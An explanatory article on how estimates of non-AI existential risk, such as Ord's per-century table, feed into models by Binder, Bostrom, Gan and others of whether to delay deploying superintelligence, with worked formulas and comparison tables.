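# Estimates of extinction and collapse risk from causes other than AI, as used in analyses of delaying AI

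## What the background hazard is and why a delay analysis needs it

The background hazard is the yearly probability that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions all contribute to it. The figure matters to AI policy because governments and AI companies may have to decide whether to delay deploying superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Waiting a year would give researchers more time to make it safe, but would also leave the world exposed for that year to every other danger, including some that a safe superintelligence might have removed.

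Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk from AI and how much background risk it adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence deployed today would have a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and that one more year of safety work would bring this down to 9.5 percent. If the background hazard were 0.01 percent a year, waiting would add little risk and would clearly be worthwhile. If it were 1 percent, waiting would add nearly twice as much risk as the safety work removes. Published estimates imply yearly hazards that differ by several orders of magnitude, more than enough to reverse the conclusion in an example like this.

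The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A person who declines to play roulette stays safe, whereas humanity has no safe option to fall back on. Bostrom prefers the comparison with a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation: a better surgeon may turn up if the patient waits, and the patient may also die waiting. (The disease in this analogy is mostly not the background hazard, a point that comes up again below.)

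### Extinction, existential catastrophe, collapse and global catastrophe

Risk researchers use four overlapping terms for disasters on this scale. The table lists them from loosest to strictest. Each example except the last meets the definition in its own row but not the one in the next row.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | An event that kills a large share of humanity; in the main forecasting studies, more than 10 percent within five years | A pandemic kills one person in eight over two years, while governments, power grids and trade keep working |
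| Collapse | The worldwide loss of industrial civilization, with or without a later recovery | A nuclear war ends industry everywhere, and the survivors' descendants rebuild it over several centuries |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential | Civilization falls and the environment is so damaged that people live as foragers ever after |
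| Extinction | The death of every human | An asteroid impact leaves no survivors |

The example of the permanent foragers comes from Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), in an interview with Andy Fitch. Ord's other example in that interview is a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes global power and never loses it. This example does not fit the table's ordering. Factories might keep running and few people need die, so it would be an existential catastrophe without being a collapse or a global catastrophe.

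Ord's usage derives from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which calls a risk existential if it threatens either the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of what that life could have become. The word "premature" matters because humanity will inevitably die out at some point. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives this as one reason to reject the simpler proposal that an existential catastrophe is just the extinction of the human species. Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization has roughly as much productive capacity and control over nature as it could ever get.

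Whether a collapse counts toward the background hazard depends on whether civilization recovers. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even if a global thermonuclear war completely destroyed civilization, and holds that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. The same paper quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. At today's population, the 99 percent war would leave about 80 million people alive. It would be a global catastrophe and almost certainly a collapse,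 but it would count toward the background hazard only if the survivors and their descendants never recovered. Estimates of the chance of global catastrophe are therefore not estimates of the background hazard, which could be much lower.

Sources define "existential risk" and related terms differently, so a reader has to check each one. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in an assessment for the US government by the research organization RAND, reserve "existential risk" for human extinction and use "global catastrophic risk" for events that would set civilization back worldwide. The review *Extinction of the human species* accepts Bostrom's broader definition but treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable, because it covers only scenarios that bear on extinction. It also notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition. In the Existential Risk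 Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting study, the questions had to be ones that someone could in principle settle. Karger explains in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the study asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Its threshold for extinction was a population below 5,000. Neither the permanent foragers, if they numbered a few million, nor the world in chains would count as extinction under that threshold.

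### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroid strikes are the standard example. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* notes that, if nobody deflects asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk (Ord's term; Bostrom calls it a "step risk") comes from passing through a change, and the standard example is the first deployment of superintelligence. The danger is concentrated during and just after deployment, and if that goes well, further years do not keep adding to it.

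Other things equal, state risks are a reason to hurry. Whether transition risks are a reason to hurry or to wait depends on whether the step gets safer with time. A delay analysis is needed because the decision about when to build superintelligence involves both kinds of risk. Waiting may reduce the transition risk, but the state risk keeps accumulating until somebody ends the vulnerable condition.

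The background hazard includes both state risks and the risks of particular steps, such as developing a new technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts asteroids, nuclear war and climate change among the state risks, but treats synthetic biology and nanotechnology as steps, and regards such steps as the largest source of existential risk outside AI. In a long delay, humanity would have to take them without a superintelligence to help. Nuclear weapons involve both kinds of risk, since inventing them was a step and living with them has been a state ever since. A single yearly rate averages over these differences. That seems tolerable for a delay of two or three years, but much less so for a delay of fifty, during which several new technologies might arrive.

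Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risk of the period before superintelligence is low compared with the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see no sign of any civilization spreading among the enormous number of stars they can observe, so some obstacle on the path from a barren planet to a spacefaring civilization must be very hard to get past (the "Great Filter"). A runaway AI that colonized the universe would be as visible as its makers, so AI of that kind cannot be the obstacle. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably some other danger that strikes early. A reader of the notes replied that the known risks, even added together, look nowhere near deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which makes it more likely that the obstacle is already behind us. The argument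 is a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but it does not provide an estimate of the yearly risk.

### The hazard as a yearly rate

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens this year, given that it has not happened yet. If a player rolls a die once a year and loses on a six, the hazard is one in six every year for as long as the game lasts. At the start, the chance that the game will end in the third year is lower, about 12 percent, because the player first has to get through two years without rolling a six.

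This conditional form suits a decision about delay. Someone deciding in 2030 whether to wait until 2031 already knows that humanity has survived to 2030, and wants to know the risk in the coming year alone. In what follows, λ (lambda) usually denotes the background hazard.

Some published hazard rates cover different causes than λ does. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), for example, uses a hazard rate for existential catastrophes of human origin. Unlike λ, that rate leaves out natural events and does not exclude AI.

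How the hazard changes over time can matter as much as its level. *What is existential security?*, an essay on Ord's book, reproduces a calculation that shows this. If humanity reduced existential risk to 1 percent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, but a catastrophe would eventually come. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth each century (1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on), it would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering one. For a delay of a few years, only the near-term hazard matters, and Bostrom expects it to rise as powerful technologies other than AI appear.

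### Ordinary mortality and AI risk are separate quantities

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's 2026 paper, or some 62 million a year, a little under 1 percent of everyone alive. Almost none of these deaths affect whether humanity survives, because new people are born. They would all still happen if the background hazard were zero.

The two rates are easy to confuse because both are hazard rates and both appear in arguments about delay. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, aging and disease are a strong reason not to wait, since a superintelligence might cure them. The calculations give each person a one-in-40 chance of dying per year, based on an average of 40 remaining years of life. The heart patient's disease stands largely for people growing old, so it is mostly not the background hazard.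 On an impersonal view, which also counts the generations who might live later, existential risk becomes the central concern and λ is the relevant rate. The two rates overlap somewhat, since each person's risk of death includes the risk of extinction. But an analyst who put one in 40 into a model of humanity's survival would be assuming a 2.5 percent chance that humanity goes extinct this year.

The estimate of λ must also exclude the risk from AI itself. Many published totals for existential risk include AI, often as the largest item. An analyst who uses such a total as the risk of waiting counts the danger of AI twice, once as the risk that delay reduces and once as a reason not to delay.

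Forecasts that sort catastrophes by cause do not always separate AI risk from background hazard in the way a delay analysis requires. Bostrom warns that AI systems just short of general human ability could spread the means to make new bioweapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to set off a major war. If a group used an existing AI model to design a pathogen, a survey might well count the result as AI risk. But postponing superintelligence would not remove that danger and may prolong it, so a delay analysis should count it with pandemics, as a risk of waiting.

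### How much of the hazard a safe superintelligence would end

Background risk counts against waiting only to the extent that superintelligence would reduce it. Analyses usually assume, as a simplification, that an aligned system, one that reliably acts as its makers and humanity would want, ends most or all of this risk once it is running. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes the strong claim that such a system could eliminate all further risks, for example by inventing defenses against asteroids or by settling space so that civilization would outlive the Earth. Bostrom more cautiously says that superintelligence could eliminate or greatly mitigate the threats, by helping states coordinate to avoid war, countering new bioweapons and advising on the consequences of large decisions. It is easier to see how a superintelligence would deflect an asteroid than how it would stop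 two governments from fighting if they ignored its advice.

The risk added by delaying an aligned superintelligence is proportional to the share of the background hazard it would remove. If λ is 0.1 percent a year and the system would remove half of it, a year of delay adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. The other half is present whether or not anyone deploys the system, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the system would remove none of the background hazard, that hazard would be no reason to deploy it sooner.

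The simplification rests on a larger claim, that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils" after which existential risk will be low. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. According to a *Summary* of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the best argument for the claim is an earlier economic model by Aschenbrenner, in which societies accept danger while they are poor and pay for safety once they are rich. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model so that technology itself raises the hazard. They still find that the hazard can rise and then fall, provided that people's desire for extra consumption declines fast enough as they get richer and that policy responds sensibly. The second condition is demanding, but if both hold, the background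 hazard would eventually decline even without superintelligence, and after its peak each further year of waiting would carry less risk than the one before.

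## How delay models use the figure and what values they have used

In 2021, Damon Binder published a deliberately simple model of the timing decision, which Bostrom calls minimalist. Its simplicity makes the effect of λ easy to see. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a version of the model's timing condition to value a pause in AI development.

In the model, a decision-maker can build a superintelligence at any moment. If the system is aligned, humanity reaches its full potential and the background hazard ends. If it is not, humanity goes extinct. The decision-maker cares only about the chance of the good outcome, so the quality of life before deployment does not affect the decision.

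### Deriving the rule

Humanity has to survive until deployment, and the system then has to be aligned. Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives for t years without superintelligence. The background hazard removes a fraction λ of that chance each year:

dS/dt = −λS

If the hazard rate λ is constant, the probability of surviving t years is S(t) = e^(−λt). At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, this probability is 99.9 percent after one year and about 90.5 percent after a century.

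Let p(t) be the chance that a system deployed at time t is aligned. The chance of the good outcome is the product of the two:

W(t) = S(t) × p(t)

To find the best moment, take the rate of change of W. Writing p′ for the yearly increase in p,

dW/dt = S × (p′ − λp)

S is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. Waiting improves the odds as long as p′/p is greater than λ, and the best moment to deploy comes when

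p′/p = λ

The decision-maker should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success exceeds the yearly background hazard.

The example near the start of the previous section shows how this differs from comparing percentage points. In that example, a year of safety work cut the AI risk from 10 percent to 9.5 percent, so the chance of success rose from 90 to 90.5 percent, a proportional gain of 0.56 percent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at any λ below 0.56 percent. This threshold is slightly higher than the 0.5 points of AI risk removed because a background catastrophe during the wait destroys only a 90 percent chance of success, and AI would have ruined the other 10 percent anyway. Waiting is always right if a year of safety work removes more points of AI risk than λ adds, and it may still be right if the work removes slightly fewer.

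To get a number, the model needs an assumption about how fast safety improves. Let r = 1 − p be the risk that a deployed system destroys humanity, and suppose it falls by a constant proportion δ (delta) each year. Then p rises by δr a year, and the rule becomes

δr / (1 − r) = λ

Multiplying out gives δr = λ − λr, and so

r = λ / (λ + δ)

The decision-maker should wait until AI risk falls to this threshold, below which another year of delay does more harm than good. Today's risk does not appear in the formula, so it affects only how long the risk takes to reach the threshold.

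### Binder's example

As an illustration, Binder sets λ at 0.1 percent a year and δ at 10 percent a year. The formula gives 0.001/0.101, so the best time to deploy is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Binder does not derive the 0.1 percent from data. The figure also isn't limited to causes other than AI, because Binder counts other people's malicious AI systems among the threats that a good superintelligence would defend against.

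The table works through these values for a starting AI risk of 10 percent.

| Years of waiting | Chance humanity survives the wait | Chance the system is aligned | Chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 97.7% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 99.8% | 95.9% |

The best wait is about 23 years. Deploying ten years earlier or later makes the result worse by less than one percentage point, and deploying immediately makes it worse by nearly seven. If the risk today were 50 percent, the threshold would still be about 1 percent and the best wait would be about 39 years.

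Binder also shows that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, the decision-maker should eventually deploy however dangerous the system is, because the hazard would otherwise destroy humanity sooner or later and any gamble is better than that. The hazard also limits how long it makes sense to wait. If deploying today has a 90 percent chance of success and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, nobody should plan to wait longer than about 105 years. By then humanity's chance of having survived would be down to 90 percent, so even a perfectly safe system would offer no better odds than deploying now. This argument fails if the background hazard declines toward zero by itself, as it might in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

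The rule can also mislead if safety progress is uneven, because it compares only this year with next year. If research stalls, p′/p may drop below λ and the rule will favor deployment, even if a breakthrough ten years later would have made the wait worthwhile. This cannot happen if δ is steady.

### Whose hazard counts

Most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about humanity's. Binder gives the example of a government under threat of nuclear war. A war could destroy the government but leave most of the world's people alive, so its yearly hazard is higher than humanity's even in fairly peaceful times. A higher hazard, λ in the formula, raises the acceptable AI risk almost in proportion as long as λ is much smaller than δ. A government that saw its own hazard as twice Binder's figure would therefore deploy at an AI risk of about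 2 percent.

Binder concludes from this that publishing a new safety technique might increase existential risk. If the technique brought the AI risk down to 1.5 percent, that would be low enough for the threatened government to deploy, but still too high from humanity's point of view. Publication does harm, however, only if a more patient developer would otherwise have deployed first, and the model does not include that assumption. If the government were the only developer, it would have deployed at 2 percent anyway, and the technique would have done some good.

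### A ledger built on Ord's figures

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the yearly gains and losses from delay directly, without a formula. It first estimates the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have caused an existential catastrophe. Ord's figure for AI over the whole century is 10 percent, but that assumes serious safety work. The paper suggests that the risk might be 90 percent or more without such work, and uses 50 percent as its estimate. Its guess that the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve at a steady pace implies that each year of delay removes about one percentage point of AI risk. The paper calls both numbers very uncertain, but argues that the right order of magnitude is enough because the risks added by delay are so much smaller.

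Those risks come from Ord's per-century estimates. Natural catastrophes add only 0.0001 percentage points of risk per year of delay. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and naturally arising pandemics bring the total state risk to about 0.003 points a year, some 300 times less than the safety work removes. If nothing else threatened humanity, the paper concludes, superintelligence could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up. (At 0.003 points a year, the total would be about 3 points.)

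The case for hurrying to build superintelligence rests on the dangers of other technologies that are immature or do not exist yet. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other human-made dangers, foreseen and unforeseen, combine to about 8 percent over the century, close to his 10 percent for AI. If superintelligence came first, humanity would face the AI risk and then have help with everything else, instead of facing the other technologies alone and then the AI risk as well. The paper's objection is that an earlier superintelligence leaves less time for alignment research, and that loss could cancel or outweigh the benefit.

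The 8 percent and 10 percent figures are both totals for a century, so comparing them is less relevant to a one-year delay than it seems. The paper estimates that one year of delay reduces AI risk by one percentage point. If the 8 percent were spread evenly over the century, that year would add about 0.08 points of risk from future technologies, so the reduction in AI risk would be about twelve times the added risk. An even spread is a crude assumption, since new technologies may arrive in clusters and most of the danger may fall late in the century.

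The paper concludes that speeding up superintelligence might reduce the total risk if the risk from other future technologies is higher than the risk from AI, or is rising. If that risk is low or falling, delay reduces the total. Even if nobody can slow the other technologies, the paper concludes that an additional year of delay might well be beneficial, but that delays of centuries probably would not be. Its preferred policy is to slow all the dangerous technologies together, so that delaying AI does not leave humanity exposed to the rest. Its list of actions likely to help across a wide range of scenarios does not include speeding up AI.

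The long delays in this ledger result as much from the assumption of steady progress as from Ord's low figures. If AI risk falls by one percentage point every year, the chance of success grows by at least 1 percent a year in relative terms until the problem is solved, and Binder's rule says to wait the whole 50 years if the hazard λ is below 1 percent a year. If instead each year removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk, the gains shrink and eventually fall below the hazard. The paper also acknowledges that, with diminishing returns, another year of alignment research eventually removes less risk than the other technologies add.

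### Exchange rates between delay and risk

In a 2025 online discussion of AI pauses, one commenter estimated that it would be worth accepting about a 0.1 percent existential risk to avoid a year of delay. If the only harm from delay were that people go on dying in the meantime, with no outside shocks such as nuclear wars or catastrophic pandemics, the commenter would accept only 0.002 percent. The commenter also thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could cut AI risk by about half, and so strongly favored one at either rate.

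These figures are exchange rates between existential risk and delay, not estimates of background hazards. Each combines a judgment about what is likely to happen with a judgment about what matters. The 0.002 percent figure depends almost entirely on values. About 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year, by the commenter's figure, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Accepting no more than a 0.002 percent existential risk to avoid a year of them means treating an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Someone who gave future generations less weight would accept more risk given the same facts.

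Others in the discussion disagreed about both values and facts. One participant called 0.1 percent very aggressive, doubted that any government would knowingly accept that risk to get AI a year sooner, and thought society would endorse a level closer to 0.01 percent. Another thought the core disagreement was about facts, and doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount. This participant also thought common-sense morality was closer to 1 percent, because people spend far more on health care than on preventing existential risk. The commenter who had given the 0.1 percent figure answered that it applied only when at least the US government was already taking strong action against AI risk and the delay was already many years long. In that situation, an outside shock could wreck the arrangement and leave someone to develop powerful AI under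 worse governance. The commenter guessed that such shocks have a probability of about 1 percent a year.

Most of the wars and pandemics covered by this 1 percent would not cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization, so it is not an estimate of λ. They matter because they would make the later arrival of AI more dangerous. If these shocks account for the whole gap between 0.002 and 0.1 percent, the commenter assumed that each one adds roughly 10 percentage points of existential risk.

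In Binder's model, a shock of this kind would reduce p, the chance that deployment goes well, and leave S unchanged. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing a tenth of p would still lower the expected product of p and S as much as a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives no number for this mechanism but describes how a war between great powers could make cooperation on AI much harder even if it came nowhere near ending civilization. An estimate of λ that counts only wars and pandemics that themselves destroy humanity's prospects will omit this harm from delay.

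### Ordinary mortality in place of the background hazard

The model in Bostrom's 2026 paper has the same structure as Binder's but maximizes a different quantity, the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. Before superintelligence, each person has a 1/40, or 2.5 percent, chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year. An immediate launch gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching if the AI risk is below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the 40 that people can expect now.

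When the launch date can vary, the calculation adds the years people live before launch to the years they can expect after it. Call the death rate before launch m₀ and the rate after it m₁. In the notation used above, the best moment to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ)

This is Binder's formula with ordinary mortality in place of λ, apart from a small correction for the deaths that would still happen after launch. With safety improving by 10 percent a year, as in Binder's example, the acceptable risk at launch is about 19 percent instead of 1 percent. If the risk today were 10 percent, the best choice would be to wait 23 years under Binder's numbers and to launch immediately under Bostrom's. The results differ because Bostrom takes the person-affecting view described earlier and Binder an impersonal one, so the two could agree on every fact, including the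 risks of nuclear war and pandemics. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis to future work, but notes that a 2003 paper of his showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view if they lowered existential risk.

The annual hazard of 1/40 is a simplification. Bostrom subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy of about 73 years and rounds the result to 40. A constant hazard of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that 2.5 percent of people die in the first year, when the actual figure is under 1 percent. More of the real deaths come later, as today's young people grow old. For a delay of a few years, the constant hazard therefore overstates the number of people who would die waiting by about a factor of three.

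Bostrom's more elaborate models depend less on the waiting hazard. In them, safety research speeds up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists and researchers can study it directly. Progress is fastest for the first weeks to months, stays good for about a year, and then brings diminishing returns. In many of these scenarios, the best pause once such a system exists lasts from a few months to a few years. Doubling the death rate to 1 in 20, as might happen if near-superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous, shortens the best pause only modestly. Cutting the rate to 1 in 1,400 lengthens the pause, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains have already arrived and partly because the model discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year. Halving the discount rate lengthens the pauses, especially where the initial AI risk is very high.

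### The hazard of AI systems already in use

Gan's model also has a hazard rate, measured by the month, but it covers only the risk that AI causes an irreversible loss of human control. It excludes asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Gan borrows the distinction between state and step risk and applies it within AI development. "State hazard" is the danger of operating the current AI model for another month, and "step hazard" is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues because the current AI model is still running.

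The benefit of pausing for a month is the fraction of later hazard that the month's safety research removes, multiplied by all the hazard still ahead. The pause also adds that month's state hazard. Gan fits the numbers to a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and describes them as that group's judgments, not estimates. The scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up) of 1.386. A month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At the start, a month's pause removes about 0.119 of cumulative hazard and adds 0.002, so it is well worth taking. Sixteen months into an uninterrupted run, a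 pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is itself dangerous and little of the hazard still lies ahead.

The state hazard at the start is 0.235 percent a month, or about 2.8 percent a year if it stayed constant. That is almost 30 times Binder's λ of 0.1 percent a year, so adding λ to Gan's model would barely change the value of an early pause. Safety progress is also much faster than in Binder's example, at 8.3 percent a month, which compounds to about 64 percent a year. In a short pause during such rapid progress, almost any published background hazard would have little effect on the decision, and the risk that matters most is from AI systems already in use.

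An analyst can add the two hazards if they keep track of which is which. It would be a serious mistake to treat Gan's 2.8 percent as a background hazard and apply it to nuclear war or disease, but an analysis of a pause in which powerful models keep running would underestimate the danger of waiting if it left the figure out.

### The hazard of technology as a whole

Economists who study the trade-off between growth and existential risk have often assumed that stagnation is perfectly safe, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe in the summary of their 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. This assumption is equivalent to setting λ to zero. If a dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is risky because the world stays exposed to it.

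In the 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through a series of technological stages, each with its own yearly hazard, and the total risk from a stage is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens every stage, so it either lowers the total risk or, if the hazard never falls far enough to allow long-term survival, makes no difference. A permanent halt eventually makes catastrophe certain, for the same reason that Binder's decision-maker must eventually deploy. They illustrate this with a world sent back to 1924. Its yearly hazard might be lower, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

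A simulation in the draft sets the present hazard of human-made existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a widely cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls, which gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of surviving all human-made dangers from now on. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of hazard. By the same arithmetic, ten years of standing still at today's hazard would lower it by roughly 0.65 points.

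Trammell and Aschenbrenner's rate is also 0.1 percent, but it doesn't support Binder's because it covers different causes and describes technology in general, whereas Binder's describes the wait for one particular system. The 0.1 percent from the 2025 discussion differs from both because it is a level of risk that somebody would accept.

The case for speed also weakens when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine this by letting the hazard depend on the pace of progress. If each discovery carries the same risk at any pace, and safety policy does not change, speed does not affect the total risk. If hurrying makes each discovery more dangerous, going slower is safer. When all the danger comes from new discoveries, stopping development is safest. Delaying superintelligence is partly a decision of this type, which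 is why Binder's model needs a term for deployment risk in addition to λ.

The table lists the quantity each analysis uses in place of λ and the other figures a reader might mistake for it.

| Model or discussion | Quantity used | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's 2021 model | Extinction from anything except the system awaiting deployment | 0.1% a year | Illustrative assumption |
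| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | Existential catastrophe from natural events, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.003 percentage points a year | Ord's per-century estimates |
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | Existential catastrophe from future technologies other than AI | About 8% a century | Ord's per-century estimates |
| Online discussion, 2025 | Existential risk worth accepting to avoid a year of delay | 0.1%, or 0.002% without outside shocks | One commenter's judgment of facts and values |
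| Online discussion, 2025 | Outside shocks that would worsen the governance of AI | About 1% a year | The same commenter's guess |
| Bostrom | Death of each person now alive, from any ordinary cause | 2.5% a year | Average of 40 remaining years of life |
| Gan | Loss of control to the AI model already running | 0.235% a month at the start, rising later | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments |
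| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Human-made existential catastrophe, including from AI | About 0.1% a year at present | Stern's 2007 figure |

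## Per-century judgements by philosophers and risk researchers

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* took its background risks from a table in Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives Ord's probability of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of eleven causes. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) knew of no other single source of estimates that came close to the table's coverage.

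### Ord's table

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
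| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

The total for natural risks equals the supervolcano figure because asteroids and exploding stars are too unlikely to change it. Ord does not count pandemics that arise "naturally" among the natural risks, and he puts the word in quotation marks, because air travel and other features of modern life affect how pandemics arise and spread.

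The numbers are Ord's own degrees of belief after weighing the evidence. They cover every kind of existential catastrophe, so they should be higher than estimates of extinction alone. They also allow for humanity's response to the dangers. The AI figure, for example, assumes serious safety work.

Ord's nuclear estimate of 1 in 1,000 is the product of a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 2 percent chance that such a war would end human potential. He gave this explanation in a 2020 interview quoted by Michael Aird, who also compiled a database of published risk estimates. Ord had expected a higher figure before researching the book. His AI estimate of 1 in 10 is the product of a 50 percent chance that somebody builds something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. All four probabilities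 are judgements informed by evidence, not measurements.

Ord warns against treating the estimates as objective or precise, and says each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". One commenter on Aird's essay suggests that the factor of 3 comes from rounding. If Ord rounded many of the figures to the nearest power of ten, rounding would have changed each of them by a factor of at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

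Aird finds the margin surprisingly narrow and thinks even the order of magnitude may still be uncertain after years of research. Other researchers' figures support this doubt. Aird's database records that Pamlin and Armstrong, in a 2015 report, put the chance that nuclear war ends humanity or permanently destroys civilization within a century at 0.005 percent, a twentieth of Ord's figure for much the same outcome. Aird also points out that estimates of the largest risks could be too high by a larger factor than they could be too low. An estimate of 1 in 30 could be a hundred times too high, but it can't be a hundred times too low, because a probability can't exceed 1.

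### The total without AI

A delay model needs the risk from everything except AI, and Ord's table has no such line. One way to get it is to combine the other entries. Shulman and Thornley, whose use of the figures comes up below, note that each entry assumes no other existential catastrophe happens during the century. If the risks are also independent, humanity's chance of escaping all of them is the product of its chances of escaping each one:

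0.9999 × 0.999³ × 0.9999 × (29/30)² × 0.98 ≈ 0.913

The terms are, in order, natural risks; nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage; natural pandemics; engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks; and other human-made risks. The combined risk is about 8.7 percent a century.

Alternatively, one can start from Ord's total and divide out AI. A total risk of 1 in 6 means a 5/6 chance of surviving the century, and an AI risk of 1 in 10 means a 9/10 chance of surviving AI. The chance of surviving everything else is then (5/6) / (9/10), or about 0.926, so the remaining risk is about 7.4 percent.

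Rounding explains most of the gap. Combining all the entries, including AI, gives 17.8 percent, while Ord's 1 in 6 is 16.7 percent. The risks may also be positively correlated, which would make the true total a little lower than the calculated one. The gap is small compared with Ord's margin of error. The non-AI total would be about 3 percent if every entry were three times too high, and about 25 percent if every entry were three times too low. Errors in different entries would probably cancel only a little, because three entries make up nearly all of the total.

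Ord's two entries for "unforeseen" and "other" human-made risks account for about 59 percent of the 8.7 percent, and engineered pandemics for another 37 percent. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics, asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together make up less than 4 percent of the total. An analyst who takes a background hazard from Ord is therefore relying mainly on the "unforeseen" and "other" entries, for which nobody has a detailed model. Without them, the total falls to about 3.6 percent.

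The "other" entry covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, contamination by microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. Since these five risks total 2 percent, at least one must be about 0.4 percent or more, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Aird guesses that dystopias and nanotechnology account for most of the 2 percent.

No one can model the "unforeseen" entry, because it covers dangers nobody has identified yet. But leaving it out would mean assuming that the present list is complete, and past lists were not. Bostrom notes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that people first conceived of many of the apparently greatest existential risks only in recent decades. That is a good reason to put the figure above zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 3 percent and 0.3 percent.

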